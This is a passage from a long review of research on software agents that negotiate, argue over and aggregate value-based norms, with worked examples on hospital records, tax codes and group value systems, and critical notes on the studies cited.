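Aydoğan and colleagues also read through individual negotiations. Negotiations with the baseline often lasted 10 to 15 rounds, with offers alternating between authorisations and prohibitions, and ended with no deal or a prohibition. Most negotiations with *Nova* ended with an authorisation. One student gave up on the baseline after 10 rounds but got an authorisation from *Nova* in 12.

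The size of the graph probably explains much of this. The options in the instructions combine into 324 possible norms. Suppose the hospital's agent ranked the options in every menu in the reverse of the students' order and treated each change of option as one step. If a student opened by asking that the agency always be allowed to modify patient records, it would take 10 steps to reach the weakest authorisation, under which one officer may read a patient's medical history with the patient's consent. Changing this to a ban would be the 11th step, and extending the ban as far as possible would take 11 more.

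The baseline would start at step 22 and concede one step per turn, so its first 12 offers would all be bans. Negotiations with it lasted an average of 11 rounds in the challenging setting and fewer than 10 in the concession setting, so it would never have offered a typical student an authorisation. The *Nova* agent, which concedes as time passes, would reach the weakest authorisation after 2 minutes and 44 seconds, regardless of the number of offers exchanged.

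This makes the baseline a weak comparison. An agent that conceded two steps per turn might have done as well as *Nova*, without any new ideas about values. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest adding altruistic, selfish and random agents to later comparisons, running many simulations between agents, and having people negotiate with each other. Having people negotiate with each other would be particularly useful, because the trial doesn't show how well two people would have done with the same instructions.

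Most students accepted the first authorisation that the *Nova* agent offered. One negotiated for five more rounds, 14 in all, to revise it. Aydoğan and colleagues found that longer negotiations led to more precise norms, which either authorised only the role that needed access or added conditions.

Accepting the first authorisation was probably a mistake for many students. The agent starts with the offers it most prefers, so its first authorisation tends to be restrictive. An authorisation that required the patient's consent fell short of the students' minimum in both settings. A ban on access also fell short, although it counted as an agreement. The paper doesn't report how many deals met the students' minimum, which would have been a more informative measure than social welfare.

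The trial also didn't test the agent against anyone who knew that repeating an extreme demand until the deadline should get them what they demanded. Telling half the students about this tactic would be an easy way to test it.

### What the students thought

The students clearly liked their agreements with *Nova* more, at least in the concession setting. In the challenging setting, one student gave *Nova* a 1 and the baseline a 10, even though the two agreements were similar. Aydoğan and colleagues think this is the main reason the difference there wasn't significant. Without that student, *Nova*'s average would rise from 6.43 to 7.33 and the baseline's would fall from 3.71 to 2.67. There is no good reason to drop the student, but in a group of seven, one person can change the result this much.

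The six failures probably affected the ratings as well, since a student who ends up with nothing after five minutes is unlikely to describe the opponent as collaborative. Comparing ratings from only the students who reached a deal with both agents would help to separate the ratings from the effect of these failures.

*Nova*'s transparency scores are less impressive, at 4.86 and 4.78, not far above the midpoint of the scale. In the challenging setting, the baseline did almost as well. This isn't surprising, since neither agent explained its offers. The question was also about whether the opponent's moves made sense, not whether the student could tell which value lay behind each one.

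A trial with assigned preferences also can't show whether an agent represents its principal well. Nobody had to describe their own idea of privacy to the software or live under the norm afterwards. Physicians or patients might have found some of the agreed norms unacceptable or unworkable. Even if *Nova* had done better on every measure, the trial would have tested only how it bargained over a single norm with one opponent.

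### Agents that care about the other side's result

The *Nova* agent considers only its own principal's values. Some researchers have built agents that also take into account how well the other side does. According to Osman, for example, the agents in *Towards the Incorporation of Social Values in Automated Negotiation Strategies* (Rodriguez Cima, de Jonge and Osman, 2024) consider social values such as fairness and equality alongside their own utility.

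An agent could do this by subtracting half the gap between the two sides' utilities from its own utility. Suppose one deal is worth 0.8 to the agent and 0.3 to its opponent, and another is worth 0.7 and 0.6. A selfish agent prefers the first deal. With the penalty, the first deal scores 0.55 and the second 0.65, so the agent prefers the second, giving up 0.1 so that its opponent gains 0.3.

Fairness in this sense describes how a deal divides the benefits, whereas privacy and safety are reasons for wanting a particular norm. An agent could split the benefits evenly between the hospital and the government agency while ignoring the patients whose records they are discussing.

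*Can social agents efficiently perform in automated negotiation?* (2021), which Aydoğan co-wrote, tests how well a "social agent" negotiates when it tries to serve both sides' utilities. The agent switches between several strategies and uses a form of tit-for-tat, answering concessions with concessions. In simulations, its deals came close to two standard definitions of a good bargain: the Nash point, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai point, which balances their gains. In some of the simulated societies the strategy was also an equilibrium, meaning that an agent couldn't do better by switching to another strategy in the set. This matters because a principal has little reason to use a considerate agent if selfish ones can exploit it.

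*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) applies a similar idea to simulated haggling between a buyer and a seller. It defines fairness as a small difference between their payoffs, and its agent reached much fairer deals than the agents it was compared with. But the agent was both designed for fairness and tested on it, so this result mainly shows that it works as designed. Some of the bargaining data came from Craigslist, a classified advertisements site, and didn't include each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. The researchers had to infer these prices and suspect that this hurt performance.

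This definition of fairness suits haggling over a price better than negotiating norms. When a buyer and a seller haggle, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses, so narrowing the gap between them doesn't reduce their combined gain. But a norm can make both sides better off by different amounts. If one norm gives the hospital and the agency 0.3 each and another gives them 0.6 and 0.8, the first is fairer by this definition, but both would prefer the second.

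An agent that takes the other side's result into account also has to estimate it. Osman describes work with Montes and Sierra on agents that judge a norm from another party's point of view by reasoning about what other agents value, an ability the work calls theory of mind. Osman expects this to eventually help agents negotiate norms. A *Nova* agent with this ability could look for edits that only slightly worsen the opponent's result, instead of assuming that the opponent will like whatever resembles its last offer.

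*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes the lack of negotiation frameworks that integrate ethical values as a crucial gap, since most research on automated negotiation concerns price. This is slightly too strong, because *Nova* and the robots that Memon and colleagues tested do negotiate over values or ethical preferences. The paper is more convincing when it says that research has not addressed negotiations over several conflicting values in which the parties are unsure of their priorities or change them along the way. The students in the *Nova* trial had neither problem, because their instructions fixed their preferences in advance.

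## Giving reasons: arguments that appeal to values

If the hospital refuses to let officers read patient records without giving a reason, the agency can't tell whether the hospital objects to the missing consent, the risk of a leak or the officers themselves. Researchers in formal argumentation build programs that can give and weigh such reasons. An argument here is a claim with the reasons for it, and the program works out which arguments can be accepted when some conflict.

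### When an attack fails

Phan Minh Dung's standard model of argumentation contains only arguments and the attacks between them. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat everything that does. Bench-Capon objected in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that people often attack each other's arguments without defeating them. For example, one person wants higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point without giving way, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

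Bench-Capon therefore linked every argument to a value that it promotes or defends, and added a ranking of the values. The ranking belongs to the audience, meaning whoever has to be convinced. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) simply defines an audience as an ordering of the values from most to least important. One rule then determines which attacks succeed:

`A defeats B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's`

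Suppose the hospital parties have put forward three arguments about patient records:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access: authorise officers with a case, because the records help them prevent violence | national security | Ban |
| Ban: keep officers out, because patients told their physicians these things in confidence | privacy | Access |
| Fear: if officers get in, some sick patients will stay away from the hospital | patient safety | Access |

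Three audiences that rank the values differently reach these results:

| Ranking | Attacks that fail | Accepted arguments | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, safety, security | Access on Ban | Ban, Fear | Prohibition |
| Security, privacy, safety | Ban on Access, Fear on Access | Access, Fear | Authorisation |
| Safety, security, privacy | Ban on Access | Ban, Fear | Prohibition |

The audience that puts security first accepts the fear argument too. It agrees that some patients will stay away, but thinks security matters more. The audience in the last row ranks privacy lowest but still accepts the ban, because the fear argument defeats the access argument and nothing else attacks the ban. The legal department could therefore win over the hospital administration, which puts patient safety first, by talking about frightened patients instead of privacy.

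All three audiences accept the fear argument. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if audiences accept it under every ranking of the values. The fear argument qualifies trivially because nothing attacks it, but he proved that an argument under attack can also qualify. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a circle, and two serve privacy while one serves security. If an audience ranks security first, the attack on the security argument fails, so the audience accepts it. If an audience ranks privacy first, the security argument's attack on one of the privacy arguments fails. That privacy argument then defeats the other, which was the security argument's only attacker, so this audience accepts the security argument too.

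Agents can thus look for common ground before they agree on a ranking. What they find depends on the list of arguments, and a new argument can change it. If figures showed that patients don't avoid hospitals that admit officers, the fear argument might be defeated, and the audience in the last row would switch to the authorisation.

### Finding conditions that make a request acceptable

When an agent gives a reason for refusing, the other agent also learns what would have to change for it to agree. Dijkstra, Prakken and de Vey Mestdagh (2007) used this idea in *An Implementation of Norm-based Agent Negotiation* to design agents for Dutch police departments, which were reluctant to share information with each other even when the law allowed it. In the departments they examined, about 80% of the information on serious crime came from informants, and a suspect confronted with that information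 may work out who supplied it.

An agent that receives a request goes through four steps:

1. If it can construct an argument that it has a duty to comply, it accepts.
2. If it can construct an argument that complying is forbidden, it rejects.
3. If complying wouldn't harm its own interests, it accepts.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a minimal set of conditions under which complying would be lawful and harmless, and makes a counteroffer with those conditions. If it finds none, it rejects.

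In their example, one department asks for everything another knows about "Soprano". The second department's agent has an item that would identify an informant. No rule requires or forbids sharing it, but exposing the informant would harm the department. The agent also has a rule that information doesn't expose its source if the recipient uses it only for statistics. It therefore offers the item for statistical purposes only, and the first department accepts. The condition works like a small norm that prohibits all other uses.

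*Nova* agents also add conditions, but they do so to weaken norms they dislike. A police agent knows which harm the condition has to prevent, so it has no reason to ask for more. "Minimal" means that the agent can't drop any of the conditions, and several sets may meet this definition. The hospital might be equally safe with the patient's written consent or with the names removed. The agency would probably much prefer the second, but the policy doesn't take this into account.

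The order of the steps causes a bigger problem. The agent looks for conditions only if the request is lawful but harmful, so it rejects a request that is forbidden as it stands, even if one condition would make it lawful. A hospital agent with a rule against disclosure without consent would reject the agency's request without mentioning consent.

The agency would then have to ask why, which the dialogue rules allow. After a rejection, the agents can switch from negotiating to persuading, and return to the negotiation once they have settled the point. In another example, a department refuses to share information about trade in explosives because sharing is forbidden when it could endanger an investigation. The requester replies that a matter of national importance is an exception. The department accepts this and shares the information on condition that the requester does not pass it on.

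Dijkstra and colleagues had not yet programmed the persuasion stage, and they searched for conditions by hand because their software couldn't reason about hypothetical cases. They had not tried the system with police officers either. Their paper shows that the policy is coherent, but not that it would make departments share more.

### An advisor that collects everyone's arguments

A single program can also collect the arguments and work out an agreement, so the parties don't have to talk to each other. Jiminy does this for machines that affect several stakeholders.

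Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, described an early version with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law's norms lead to the argument that the house should alert the police, while the parents' and the manufacturer's norms lead to arguments against this. The program finds two internally consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against, and compares the values they serve. The example ranks legality highest. Under one way of comparing sets of values, the house calls the police, and under another the two sets tie. If the parents' responsibility were ranked highest instead, the house would not call the police under the first method. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking, which the program takes as given.

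Five years later, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, gave up the fixed ranking because the parties might never agree on one. In this version, every stakeholder supplies its norms in advance, and the program turns them into arguments. It then goes through up to four stages, stopping as soon as the recommended duties no longer conflict:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend on their own.
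2. It pools the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It pools the norms, which allows it to build arguments from several stakeholders' rules.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation.

The running example is a smart speaker in Norway that detects signs of a serious danger to society. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without asking the user. The user's norms require it to protect privacy, but also to report grave dangers. The law's norms require it to comply with the law. After the second stage, the speaker can either collect data and report the danger, or protect the user's privacy.

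In the third stage, the program combines two rules. According to the manufacturer, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. According to the law, anyone doing business there must follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together, these rules produce a new argument for following the GDPR, but it leaves the speaker worse off, with three incompatible packages of duties instead of two. In a variant of the example where the law instead permits the company not to protect privacy, the same stage leaves only one package, which is to comply with the law and report the danger.

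The original example needs the priority rules, which put the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data and above the user when there is a danger. With these priorities, only one package remains, in which the speaker obeys the law, follows the GDPR and reports the danger.

The program can explain such a result by naming the argument behind it, the attacks on that argument and what defeated them. But the explanation assumes a shared list of incompatible statements. The example treats complying with the law and protecting the user's privacy as incompatible, which is odd when the law includes the GDPR, which protects privacy. Whoever writes the list can make an argument lose even if no one has answered it.

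Somebody also has to write all the norms and their exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments automatically, as part of a system in which advisors like Jiminy supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, a University of Luxembourg project funded from 2025 to 2028, plans to reintroduce dialogue, in which software representatives of the stakeholders would try to persuade one another. It will also study what strategies they should use. Its publication page lists only the 2023 paper that preceded the project.

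### Judging a norm by someone else's values

An agent that wants to persuade another has to know which reasons will matter to it. Montes, Osman and Sierra address this with agents that can judge a norm from another party's point of view. In terms of the alignment formula from Sierra and colleagues, the agent replaces its own preferences between states with its model of the other agent's preferences.

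Take the earlier example in which a hospital record can be sealed, shared with the ward or leaked. A norm that allows sharing scored −0.2 for privacy and 0.3 for patient safety. If the norm also made leaks impossible, for instance by keeping the records on a closed system, only three of the four paths would remain, and the averages would be about −0.07 and 0.27. Suppose the legal department weights privacy at 0.6 and safety at 0.3, and believes that the administration does the reverse. National security has the remaining 0.1 on both sides, and the norms don't affect it:

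| Norm | Legal department's score | Its estimate for the administration |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing allowed | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sharing allowed, leaks impossible | 0.04 | 0.14 |

If the legal department's agent considered only its own score for the first two norms, it would insist on no sharing. Once it estimates the administration's scores, it can see that the administration would lose a lot under that norm and that the closed system would suit both of them.

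The estimate is only as accurate as the model it is based on. Knowing the other agent's weights isn't enough, because the two agents may mean different things by "privacy", as the four friends did by "power". The agent must either infer the other's values from behaviour, which is difficult, or be told about them.

### Explaining a broken rule

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) studies how much an agent should tell others when it gives reasons for its actions, including when it breaks a norm. For instance, Bella comes to the office without a mask. She could tell her colleague Alice that there is no infection risk and that masks give her eczema. But both of them care about health, so the first reason is enough, and Bella doesn't need to mention her eczema.

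Agents that use the Exanna method explain their actions without mentioning private facts unrelated to their own values and the listener's. The listener adds the facts it hears to its own beliefs, works out what it would have done, and accepts the explanation if it would have done the same.

The simulation had 200 agents, who moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic and decided whether to wear a mask. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies, in which agents shared everything they knew, shared the rules behind their decisions, or used Exanna. They ran each simulation ten times for 30,000 steps:

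| Average | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Social experience combines an agent's own payoff with the reactions of others. Exanna's advantages in acceptance and social experience are statistically significant, but an increase from 58% to 60% is small. The privacy result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers designed the agents to withhold information.

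Some of the improvement in social experience may come from agents giving in rather than from better explanations, because Exanna agents met with more disapproval at first and then learned to deviate from their own goals. The simulation also had no society in which agents gave no reasons, so it can't show that giving reasons is better than giving none. It suggests that agents can hold back some private information without making agreement harder, at least when each agent cares about a single value and everyone can tell which one it is.

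In later work by Memon and colleagues, robots give reasons while they negotiate. The 2026 research agenda that Ajmeri and Singh co-wrote shifts the focus from excusing a breach to changing the norm itself.

### What a reason gives away

Aydoğan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators could ask about each other's objectives. These experiments are more direct evidence that disclosure improves agreements, but the benefit depends on what the other side does with the information.

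The agency, for example, wanted access only for officers who present a case. If it learns how much the hospital cares about privacy, it can demand unconditional access, then offer as a "concession" that officers will present a case, and ask for agency-wide access in return. If the hospital also reveals which deals it considers barely better than no deal, the agency can propose one of those and refuse to change its offer.

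An agent can reduce this risk by naming the value that an offer harms while keeping its weights and minimum private. The agency could still think of removing the names from the records, but it couldn't calculate how much more to demand. This doesn't help when the reason itself is secret. If a police agent says it is refusing a request because it would expose an informant, it reveals that there is an informant. In the Soprano example, the agent states only its condition, though an experienced detective could probably guess the reason for it.

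Tzeng and colleagues didn't test any of this, because their agents never use what they learn about each other to bargain. An agent that can gain from what other agents tell it may also be willing to make up reasons.

### When the parties rank values differently

Reasons help the parties settle disagreements about facts. If the hospital says it bans officers because patients would otherwise stay away, the agency can dispute that prediction, and everyone can see that the ban depends on it.

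The parties may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the norm. Suppose the agency and the legal department both accept that officers would prevent some violence and that patients would lose some privacy, but the agency ranks security first and the department ranks privacy first. Under Bench-Capon's framework, each reaches a clear but conflicting answer. They can look for a new argument that both would accept, or one of them can change its ranking, but the framework gives neither a reason to do so.

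Liao and colleagues (2018) suggest adding another layer of argument to settle the ranking. This might help if a party hasn't thought its ranking through. But the new arguments would also appeal to values, so each further layer can raise the same problem. The department might argue that privacy should come first because people can't live freely under constant observation, but this will persuade the agency only if it ranks freedom highly enough.

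The 2023 version of Jiminy ranks stakeholders instead of values, and assumes that somebody has already written the rules for ranking them. In the smart speaker example, the speaker reports the danger because one of those rules puts the law above the user, but none of the stakeholders' arguments supports that rule.

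## Replacing the bargain with a calculation

Arguments may fail to reconcile the parties' rankings, and bargaining may end without a deal. A computer can still choose norms by combining the parties' value systems into one, a step known as aggregation, and then picking the norms that best serve the combined system. The parties don't have to persuade each other or make concessions. Most researchers work on either aggregation or norm selection and take the other as given.

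### Picking norms from a list

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, start with a list of candidate norms and a ranking of society's values, and let a program decide which norms to adopt. A regulator first marks how the norms relate to each other. Some pairs are incompatible and others are interchangeable, so the program may adopt only one norm from each pair. A norm can also generalise another, as a duty on all staff covers a duty on nurses, and adopting both would be redundant. Among the sets of norms that respect these limits and the budget, the program looks for the one with the highest total:

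`Σ_n x_n × [ w_r × r(n)/R − w_c × cost(n)/b + w_v × u(n)/V ]`

Here x_n is 1 if the program adopts norm n and 0 if it doesn't. The first term, r(n), is the norm's "representation power", which grows with the number of other candidates it generalises. The second is its cost as a share of the budget b. The third, u(n), is its support for society's values. R and V put the terms on a common scale, and the weights w add up to 1. (The full formula also has a constant, which doesn't affect which norms win.)

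To calculate u(n), the program multiplies how far the norm promotes each value, from −1 to 1, by the importance of that value, and adds up the results. Each value's importance is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the importance of the values directly below it in the ranking.

The example is border control at an airport, in a society that prefers free movement to safety. One of the five candidate norms lets all passengers cross. Another requires passengers to register a passport, and the remaining three require a form from everyone, from locals and from visitors, respectively. The first norm fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four do the reverse.

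If both random numbers are 1, safety has an importance of 1 and free movement has an importance of 2. Free crossing then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the other norms scores 1 − 2 = −1. So when only values count, the program should adopt free crossing alone. But Serramia and colleagues say the best answer is free crossing plus a form for either locals or visitors. That combination scores 0, and it is best only if the program ignores demotion.

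The combination is also odd because free crossing means crossing without any further step, and a visitor who must fill in a form can't do that. The program allows the combination because the regulator marked free crossing as incompatible only with the duties on all passengers. As with Jiminy's list of incompatible statements, whoever writes down the relations has a lot of influence over the result.

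The random numbers are a more serious problem. They are meant to break ties, but they can also determine which of two values wins when the regulator can't say which matters more. A hospital that left privacy and national security unranked would in effect leave the handling of its patients' records to chance.

The method's great advantage is that it can handle long lists of norms. The problem is NP-hard, so large cases can in principle take impractically long, but a standard solver needed a median of only 227 seconds for 5,000 candidate norms with randomly assigned values, compared with 199 seconds without values. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, had pointed to Madrid's participation website, which hosted more than two thousand local proposals. The 2018 paper suggests using the program for Parlement et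 Citoyens, a French website where consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017. On such a site, "representation" would count proposals rather than people, so a small group that filed many proposals could outweigh a large group that filed one.

Adding up scores also lets many mediocre norms beat one good one, a drawback that Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar point out in their own method in *Value-aligned AI*. Suppose patient safety has an importance of 4 and convenience 1. A duty to share records in an emergency scores 4, while five small norms about parking and visiting hours score 1 each, or 5 together. If the budget covers either the duty or the five small norms, the program picks the small ones.

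They now favour a method without numbers. It ranks norms by the values they promote or demote, then compares sets of norms, starting with their best norms. The emergency duty would therefore outrank any number of parking rules. This creates the opposite risk, that a norm with a tiny benefit for the top value will outrank a dozen norms that do a lot for the second. Finer labels, such as "promotes slightly", would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to decide where "slightly" ranks.

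### Tuning a tax code

In these programs, a person enters how far each norm promotes each value, and that person may be wrong. Sileno and Zurek note that norms may fail to promote the values regulators had in mind. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) therefore measures the effects of norms in a simulated society.

The society has 200 citizens in five equal wealth groups, and ten of them try to evade taxes. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the money the state pays back, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine. The state invests what it collects at a 5% return before paying it back. The program can change the numbers in these norms but can't add new norms.

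Montes and Sierra define two values:

`equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index`

`fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1`

A genetic algorithm searches for the best numbers. It starts with random tax codes, keeps those that score well, combines them into new ones and repeats the process. It scores each code by its average result over 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

| | Equality | Fairness |
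|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.33 | −0.60 |
| Code tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Code tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The first row isn't in the paper but follows from the set-up. Wealth starts evenly spread between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of one third, and about a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest group.

The code tuned for equality scores −0.28 for fairness, an improvement on the −0.60 in that row. Montes and Sierra conclude from the −0.28 that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, but by their definition this code makes the society fairer, though much less so than a code designed for fairness.

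They also use the Shapley value from game theory to calculate how much each norm contributes. This is the average gain from adding a norm, taken over every order in which the four could be added. Of the 0.62 gain in equality, the tax rates contribute 0.50 and the fine only 0.01. For fairness, the fine contributes 0.41, slightly less than detection and redistribution. A regulator could use such figures to drop norms that contribute little.

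But the fine only moves money in this simulation. The evaders never change their behaviour, however harsh the penalty, and nobody else starts evading when taxes rise. The definition of fairness is also strange because it only considers where the evaders end up. The code tuned for fairness taxes the two richest groups at 72% and 66% and pays 42% of the fund to the middle group. This pushes evaders to the bottom but also makes many honest citizens poorer. Those citizens would surely object if they had a say, but Montes and Sierra assume that the agents have no part in making the norms.

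*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) adapts this society to serve several values at once. The paper's model, NOVA, is unrelated to *Nova*. NOVA's algorithms search for tax codes that no other code "dominates", meaning that no other code does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. For example, the two tuned codes in the table don't dominate each other. The citizens then vote on the remaining codes.

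The winning code scored 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality, a much better balance than either of the tuned codes. But the scores aren't directly comparable. The winning code catches 92% of evaders, although the paper caps the rate at 50% and Montes and Sierra's codes kept to that cap. Its redistribution shares also add up to 276% of the fund instead of 100%.

The vote has little to do with the citizens' values, so it is no substitute for their consent. Each citizen picks a norm at random and votes for the code that sets the highest number for that norm. As described, a citizen who picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on their own group. In a version with five values, the poorest group valued paying a low tax rate, but the winning code taxed that group at 71%.

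### Merging value systems into one

All these programs need to know whose values to serve. If the parties have different value systems, something has to combine them first. Lera-Leri and colleagues do this with a single formula that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use as their point of comparison. For one number, such as a score for how well an option serves a value, the idea is to choose the x that makes this as small as possible:

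`( Σ_i |x − x_i|^p )^(1/p)`

Here x_i is party i's own number. The parameter p ranges from 1 to infinity, and a higher p gives more weight to large disagreements. At p = 1 the formula minimises the total distance from the parties' numbers, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. At infinity it minimises the distance to the furthest party's number, which they call the egalitarian solution.

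The four friends who were choosing between a private car and car sharing show the difference. They score the private car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1:

| p | Agreed score | Total distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| infinity | 4 | 8 | 3 |

At p = 1 the agreed score is the median, so it would stay at 3 even if the first friend's score were 4 instead of 7. At p = ∞ it is halfway between the lowest and highest scores, so the two friends in the middle have no influence. Choosing p is much like choosing between majority and arbitration methods in the block of flats, except that the agents there could argue over the method as part of the negotiation, while here whoever sets p chooses for them.

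A single consensus may also match nobody's opinion. Two of the friends disagree about the private car on every value, so the average of their scores is an opinion neither holds.

### One agreement for each group

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore allow several agreements. Each agent has a value system and two tolerances, which state how far it will move on its scores and on its weights. The method, which needs no central computer, then works like this:

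1. Two agents form a link if both their scores and their weights are closer together than the smaller of their tolerances.
2. Each agent moves a little towards the agents it has links with, and a little back towards its own original value system.
3. The agents check their distances again. They drop links that have become too long and can form new ones.
4. They repeat the last two steps, with an ever weaker pull back to the original, until every group of linked agents has settled on one value system.

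An agent's utility falls with the square of the distance between the group's scores and its own. It falls faster for values the agent cares about:

`utility = − Σ ( (group score − own score) / (1 − own weight) )²`

The sum runs over all the scores in the table, and the weights have a similar formula. Each group gets the value system that maximises the sum of its members' utilities.

The method should only produce agreements within every member's tolerance, but the printed rules don't guarantee this. They compare the agents' current positions with each other, not with where each agent started. Suppose five agents care equally about a score, each have a tolerance of 5, and want the score to be 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 respectively. Each is linked to the next, so they form a chain and all settle on 8. The two at the ends have then moved by 8, which exceeds their tolerance. An extra check against the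 starting position would fix this, but it would leave more agents without a group.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on the 876 Dutch participants who had assessed energy policies and on the value systems of 36 European countries. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would move. The researchers gave everyone the same tolerance and set it from the distances between pairs of participants or countries:

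| Tolerance | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Greatest distance | 1 | not run |

At the lowest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the eight groups, which bring nearly the same gains in utility and are easier to interpret. The priorities of these eight groups differ so much that one ranks becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first and another ranks it last.

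With two groups, the countries split roughly into a more religious East, along with Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive West. The paper reports that the more religious group judged both divorce and homosexual parents more favourably. One would expect the opposite, so the labels on the two sets of scores have probably been swapped.

In both cases, people's utilities were generally higher than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some of this improvement is automatic, because splitting people into more like-minded groups brings each agreement closer to its members' views. With 876 groups of one, everybody would get a perfect result. A better test would be whether a municipality makes better decisions with eight agreements than with one.

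### Is the group agreement egalitarian?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that their method's result could be considered egalitarian because it maximises the sum of utilities within a group. This is a mistake, perhaps only in wording, since maximising a sum is the standard definition of a utilitarian rule. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) defines the utilitarian rule as the average utility and the egalitarian rule as the utility of the worst-off agent. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) also treats them as separate standards, and looks for a different test of which deals agents should accept in an egalitarian society.

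The friends' scores for the private car's safety show that the two rules give different answers. The weights they give to safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four are in one group, the score with the highest sum of utilities is a weighted mean, in which each friend counts for 1/(1 − weight)²:

`(1.56 × 7 + 6.25 × 3 + 2.04 × 3 + 2.78 × 1) / (1.56 + 6.25 + 2.04 + 2.78) ≈ 3.05`

The second friend cares most about safety and has half the total influence. The first friend is the worst off, with a utility of −24.3. An egalitarian rule would raise the agreed score to 3.57, where the first and fourth friends are equally badly off at −18.4. This would lower the sum of utilities from −36.1 to −39.4, so the method rejects it.

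The claim is still partly right, because squaring the distances makes large disagreements count for more than they would at p = 1. An agent that is far from everyone else can also end up outside the group instead of having to accept its result, but this protects the agent only if it doesn't have to live under the norm that the others choose. Elsewhere the paper more accurately calls the method a mix of utilitarian and egalitarian principles.

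### What one exaggerated weight can do

The agents supply the weights in the formula, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the first friend reports a weight of 0.8 for safety instead of 0.2, his influence on the safety scores rises from 1.56 to 25, more than twice that of the other three combined, and the agreed safety score for the private car rises from 3.05 to 5.62.

The lie has a price. Weights have to add up to 1, so he has only 0.2 left for power and tradition, which really have a weight of 0.4 each for him. If he splits it evenly, the complete calculation for the group gives these results:

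| | Honest | Safety exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Private car, power | 3.74 | 3.17 |
| Private car, tradition | 3.49 | 2.65 |
| Private car, safety | 3.05 | 5.62 |
| Group's weight for safety | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Overall score, private car | 3.39 | 4.80 |
| Overall score, car sharing | 4.47 | 3.12 |

The lie is worth it if he cares more about the trip than about the group's table of scores. It moves the group's scores further from his on the two values he cares about most, and his utility for the whole table, the method's own measure, falls from −172 to −192. But he also gets to travel by private car, which he prefers by 7 to 1.

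Unlike Marie with her holiday plans, he doesn't need to know much about his friends to do this. He only has to pick one value and exaggerate it. The tolerances offer some protection, because his false weights are 0.65 away from the third friend's instead of 0.24, so the two may not form a link. But they can still end up in the same group through the other two friends.

### A rule that resists lying

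Some formulas give people no reason to misreport. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) looked for such formulas in a similar setting, the review of scientific papers. Reviewers score each paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then give an overall recommendation. They weigh the criteria differently, much as people weigh values differently, and the aim is to find one way of turning scores into recommendations that represents all the reviewers.

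Their family of formulas has two parameters. For agreed recommendations f(a), the loss is:

`( Σ_i [ Σ_a |y_ia − f(a)|^p ]^(q/p) )^(1/q)`

Here y_ia is reviewer i's recommendation for paper a. The parameter p sets how each reviewer's disagreements are combined across papers, and q sets how the results are combined across reviewers. When there is only one number to agree on, q plays the same role as p in the work of Lera-Leri and colleagues.

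Noothigattu and colleagues set three requirements, or axioms:

- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the agreed one is the same.
- **Efficiency:** if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as good as another's at every position, its agreed recommendation is at least as high.
- **Strategyproofness:** no reviewer can bring the agreed recommendations closer to their own by misreporting them.

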